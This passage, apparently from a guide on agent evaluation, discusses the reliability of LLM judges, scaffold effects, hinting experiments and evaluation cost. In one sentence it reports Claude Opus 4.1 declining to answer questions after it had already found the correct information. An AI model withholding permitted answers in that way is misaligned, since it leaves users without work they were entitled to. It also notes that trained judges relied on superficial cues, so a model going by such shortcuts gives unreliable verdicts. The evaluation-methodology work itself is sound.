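Reading hundreds of logs is slow, so evaluators often use a language model to judge them. Models are fairly good at judging whether a run succeeded. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), the best judge reached 90.9% accuracy, and its estimates of 24 agents' success rates closely tracked human estimates.

Finding the cause of a failure is harder. The method in *FALAT* (2026) for locating the faulty step in logs from multi-agent systems found the exact step in 46.0% of failures on one set of logs and 29.1% on another, though it identified the responsible agent in about 70% of failures on both. Judges also disagree. *ReCast* (2026) used three leading models to label 1,496 failed runs, and all three chose the same faulty step in 766 of them, or about half. In another 384 runs, no step got a majority, and people had to decide.

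A judge's high score on a test of locating errors can be misleading. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested judges on 311 runs, each with an error planted at a known step. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 named the right step in 56% to 59% of them. A simple classifier that read each step in isolation, without seeing the task, got all 311 right, so the planted errors evidently had recognizable wording. Judges trained on the labels also scored almost 100%, but they had learned to rely on where the agent's written reasoning stopped. When Xu and Gao added more reasoning after the error, these judges' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. An evaluator should therefore test a judge on failures that occurred naturally on the tasks being evaluated.

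Labeling errors also bias the result, usually towards an even split. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time about both kinds of failure. It will label 42% of failures as discovery failures if the true share is 30%, and 56% if the true share is 64%.

Narrow questions about visible behaviour are safer. Kapoor and colleagues asked a judge whether, for example, an agent had repeated the same failed click without changing anything. People who checked samples of the flagged runs from three benchmarks agreed with 87% to 100% of the flags. They did not check how many cases the judge had missed, which would require reading unflagged runs too. For the shop, it makes sense to let a program record encounter and uptake, let a judge answer narrow questions such as whether the agent noticed the duplicates, and use the hinted runs to separate discovery failures from execution failures.

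### Repeat the test in a second scaffold

A scaffold can contain much of what a hint would supply. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an automatic optimizer to rewrite the scaffold around a small model that processed budget requests. The new scaffold had a fixed plan, fewer tools and a check that stopped the agent from sending the same message twice. The success rate rose from 75.0% to 98.3%, which would leave hardly any failures for a hint to remove, even though the model itself had not changed. Across seven tasks and three small models, scaffolds optimized this way brought significant gains in 16 of 21 cases. More capable models gained more, so a scaffold can't fully replace missing ability.

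An unsuitable scaffold can also hide ability completely. Kapoor and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 solved none of 50 software repairs in a general-purpose scaffold and 46% of them in one built for that kind of work.

The wording of the instructions also matters. AssistantBench tells agents not to guess, and Kapoor and colleagues saw Claude Opus 4.1 decline to answer some questions after it had found the right information. Someone reading the log could take this for a discovery failure or an execution failure, depending on what they expect. Sometimes changing the tools has a much larger effect than changing the wording. When Wiedmann and colleagues used their firmest instructions to verify answers, the share of runs that checked against real reference data rose only from 19% to 22%. Giving the agents a tool for checking roughly tripled that share.

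The evaluator should keep the scaffold and the rest of the prompt fixed while changing the hints, and can then repeat the unaided condition and the most informative hint in a second scaffold. If the hint removes most failures in one scaffold and few in the other, a conclusion drawn from either scaffold alone doesn't hold for the model in general.

### Is it worth the cost?

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* cost about $40,000, or slightly under $2 per run. At that price, the 1,200 runs in the worked example would cost about $2,200. But the price varies enormously between tasks. Evaluating a single model once cost $13 on average on the cheapest benchmark and over $450 on the most expensive, and Kapoor and colleagues could mostly afford only one run per task. Hinted runs may cost less than unaided ones, since agents with more information took less time and cost less in the experiments by Wiedmann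 and colleagues.

An evaluator with little money can start with two conditions, an unaided run and a run with a hint that names the method. If the scores are close, the intermediate hints are unlikely to add much. If they are far apart, the intermediate hints may be worth paying for.

Giving hints only on the tasks that the agent has failed saves money, but it can make the hints look more effective than they are. An agent that solves a task 30% of the time will often fail on the first try, and it has a 30% chance of succeeding on the second even without a hint. The evaluator would also have to rerun the failed tasks without hints and compare those runs with the hinted ones.

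A single success rate, with its confidence interval, is enough to predict how an agent will do unattended in the same scaffold, with the same information and budget. A buyer choosing between two finished products, for example, doesn't need to know why one fails. The success rate is also enough when the agent nearly always succeeds, or when its unaided score already shows a dangerous ability. An evaluator needs more evidence to claim that the agent can't do something, or to decide whether to spend money on better documentation or on a better model.
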